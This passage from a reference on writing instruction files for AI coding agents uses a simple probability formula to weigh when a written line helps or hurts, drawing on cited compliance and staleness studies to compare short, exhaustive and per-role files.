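A simple formula can help to judge whether a particular line is worth writing. It is this reference's own, and nobody has tested it. Consider one choice with a right answer, such as whether to store an amount in cents or dollars, and three probabilities:

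- *g* is the chance that the agent guesses right without the line.
- *k* is the chance that the line is current, so that following it gives the right result.
- *c* is the chance that the agent follows the line.

Without the line, the agent is right with probability *g*. With it, there are two possibilities. The agent follows the line with probability *c*, and is then right with probability *k*. Otherwise it ignores the line and guesses as before, and is right with probability *g*. Adding these together gives:

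chance of a right result with the line = ck + (1 − c)g = g + c(k − g)

Writing the line therefore changes the chance of a right result by **c(k − g)**. The table uses c = 0.6 and k = 0.9.

| Chance of guessing right (g) | Chance of a right result with the line | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.740 | +0.240 |
| 0.80 | 0.860 | +0.060 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 0.924 | −0.036 |

The line helps if it is more reliable than the agent's guess and hurts if it is less reliable. The value of *c* changes the size of the effect but not its direction. An agent that follows instructions more faithfully therefore gains more from good lines and loses more from bad ones.

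Suppose *k* in the formula covers misreadings and unforeseen cases as well as staleness, so that it is the chance that acting on the line gives the developer what they want. The sceptic's premises about interpretation, unforeseen cases and ageing are then reasons why *k* is less than 1. But to show that the line is useless, the sceptic would have to show that *k* is no greater than *g*. The premise about unnoticed preferences is different because it concerns lines that nobody writes. Without those lines, the agent guesses as before and the gap doesn't move.

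### What the numbers can and can't show

The value 0.6 for *c* is close to the average compliance that Voria and colleagues measured, but they found that agents followed most rules either always or never. The gain is zero for a rule that agents never follow, however good the rule is.

Measured compliance can also be higher than *c*, because some agents would have complied without the line. For a current line, the share of compliant work is c + (1 − c)g. If that share is 60% and g is 0.5, then *c* is only 0.2, and the gain falls from 0.24 to 0.08. McMillan's tracking comment avoids this problem, since agents never wrote it without the rule. With the rule, they wrote it in about 63% of functions, so 0.6 is a reasonable value of *c* for at least one rule.

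Agents may not follow current and stale lines equally often, either. A current line makes a difference when the agent would otherwise have guessed wrong, and a stale line makes a difference when it would have guessed right. With c₁ for current lines and c₀ for stale ones, the change is:

c₁k(1 − g) − c₀(1 − k)g

Xu and Wu's agents followed the stale file in 90.1% of their choices. With c₀ = 0.9 to match that rate, c₁ = 0.6 and k still at 0.9, the gain at g = 0.5 falls slightly, from 0.24 to 0.225, but the loss at g = 0.96 nearly doubles, from 0.036 to 0.065. This is only an illustration, because c₀ and c₁ come from different agents and different kinds of rule.

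The value of *k* falls as a line gets older. Ghimire and Damian found that 2.6% of mentions of files and folders went stale over a median of 1.7 months. If a line started out correct, went stale at that rate and was never repaired, *k* would fall to 0.96 in under three months, to 0.9 in about seven months and to 0.5 in almost four years. A line that agents would guess correctly half the time could therefore be useful for years, while one they would guess correctly 96% of the time should be deleted within a few months. Conventions may age faster or more slowly than file paths.

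The formula leaves out three things that could change the answer:

- **Cost.** Every line takes time to write and adds text for the model to read in each session. Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files made agents about 20% more expensive to run, so a line with a tiny benefit may not be worth its share.
- **Interactions between lines.** Two lines can contradict each other, and a line can affect choices it wasn't about. Osmani's example is a passing mention that a project uses tRPC, a library for communicating with a server. If only a few old endpoints use it, the mention could still lead the agent to choose it for new ones. He offers no measurement of this effect.
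- **Unequal harms.** Some wrong results are much worse than others. Suppose a mistake caused by a stale line costs *h* times as much as an ordinary wrong guess. The line is then worth having only if 1 − g > h(1 − k). At g = 0.5 and k = 0.9, it still pays as long as *h* is below 5.

Unequal harms can also justify a line that rarely changes the result. "Never commit passwords" is unlikely to go stale, so *k* is close to 1. If agents already avoid the mistake 99% of the time, the line raises the chance of a right result by at most 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. That is at most six sessions in a thousand, but one leaked password can do far more harm than including the line.

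### Write only what the code can't show

Osmani advises leaving out anything the agent could find out by reading the code. For example, he would keep a line saying that the tests give misleading results without a particular option, but delete a description of the folders. His figures on whether instruction files help come from an earlier version of a paper that Gloaguen and colleagues have since revised, but the formula supports his advice for a different reason. If the agent reliably learns something from the code, *g* is close to 1, so a line about it adds little, and the line can become outdated.

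But an agent that could find something in the code may not find it or act on it. Without a written standard, Mohammadi and colleagues' agents usually failed to follow the good code around them. Osmani's own list of lines to keep includes a warning not to delete anything from a deprecated folder, because three production modules import it. An agent could discover those imports with one search, but it might not search before deleting. It would be better to ask how often the agent makes the right choice without the line, which a developer can estimate by removing the line and giving the agent the same task a few times.

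Osmani also recommends treating a new line in the instruction file as a sign that something in the project needs fixing. If agents keep putting files in the wrong folder, the team could reorganise the folders and then delete the line. This raises *g*, leaves no text to go stale, and helps new human contributors too. It won't work for a preference such as "no new dependencies", which doesn't come from any fault in the code.

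### Write everything down

Few people openly defend the opposite advice, but developers follow something like it when they generate a file with `/init` and commit the result. The best argument for it is that developers are bad at predicting what an agent will guess, so they will leave out lines that would have helped.

Suppose a file has 20 lines, all of which apply to the task. The agent would guess right half the time on four of them and 96% of the time on the other 16. With c = 0.6, the expected number of extra right choices per session is:

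| | Only the four useful lines | All 20 lines |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.9 | +0.96 | +0.38 |
| k = 0.8 | +0.72 | −0.82 |

When 90% of the lines are current, the long file still helps, but less than half as much as the short one. At 80%, the long file does more harm than good, while the short file's four useful lines are still well worth having. A team that writes everything down therefore has to keep all of it current, and long files are the hardest to maintain.

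The advice makes more sense for a project whose conventions are unusual throughout, because then *g* is low for most lines. It also makes sense for documents that agents don't load automatically. A full description of the architecture may help a new colleague, and an agent can open it when it needs to.

### Give each role its own instructions

Sarajčić objects to giving every agent the same instruction file, and in Kogen he gives each role its own instructions. For example, an instruction to stay read-only suits a reviewer but would stop the coding agent from writing code. He has an interest in the question because Kogen is his product, and he offers no measurements.

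In the formula, the same line can have a different *k* for each role. Suppose acting on a line is right 95% of the time for an agent that writes code and 30% of the time for one that reviews it, and each does half of the sessions. If both would guess right 70% of the time, then at c = 0.6:

- In a shared file, the average *k* is 0.625, and the line lowers the chance of a right result by 0.045.
- In the coding agent's file only, it raises the chance by 0.15 in half of the sessions, or 0.075 on average.

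Moving the line turns a loss into a gain, even though its wording stays the same. The team could instead keep one file and begin the line with "When writing code", but agents don't always handle conditions well. In Tsuchida and colleagues' test, Sonnet 5 followed a conditional rule about half as often as a direct instruction.

Separate files lose this benefit for lines that every role needs, such as the one about cents, because the team has to keep several copies current. Sarajčić would move rules that must hold for everyone out of the files and into mechanisms that enforce them. This works for the parts of the cents rule that a program can check. For the rest, a small shared file alongside the separate ones would be easier to maintain than a copy for each role.
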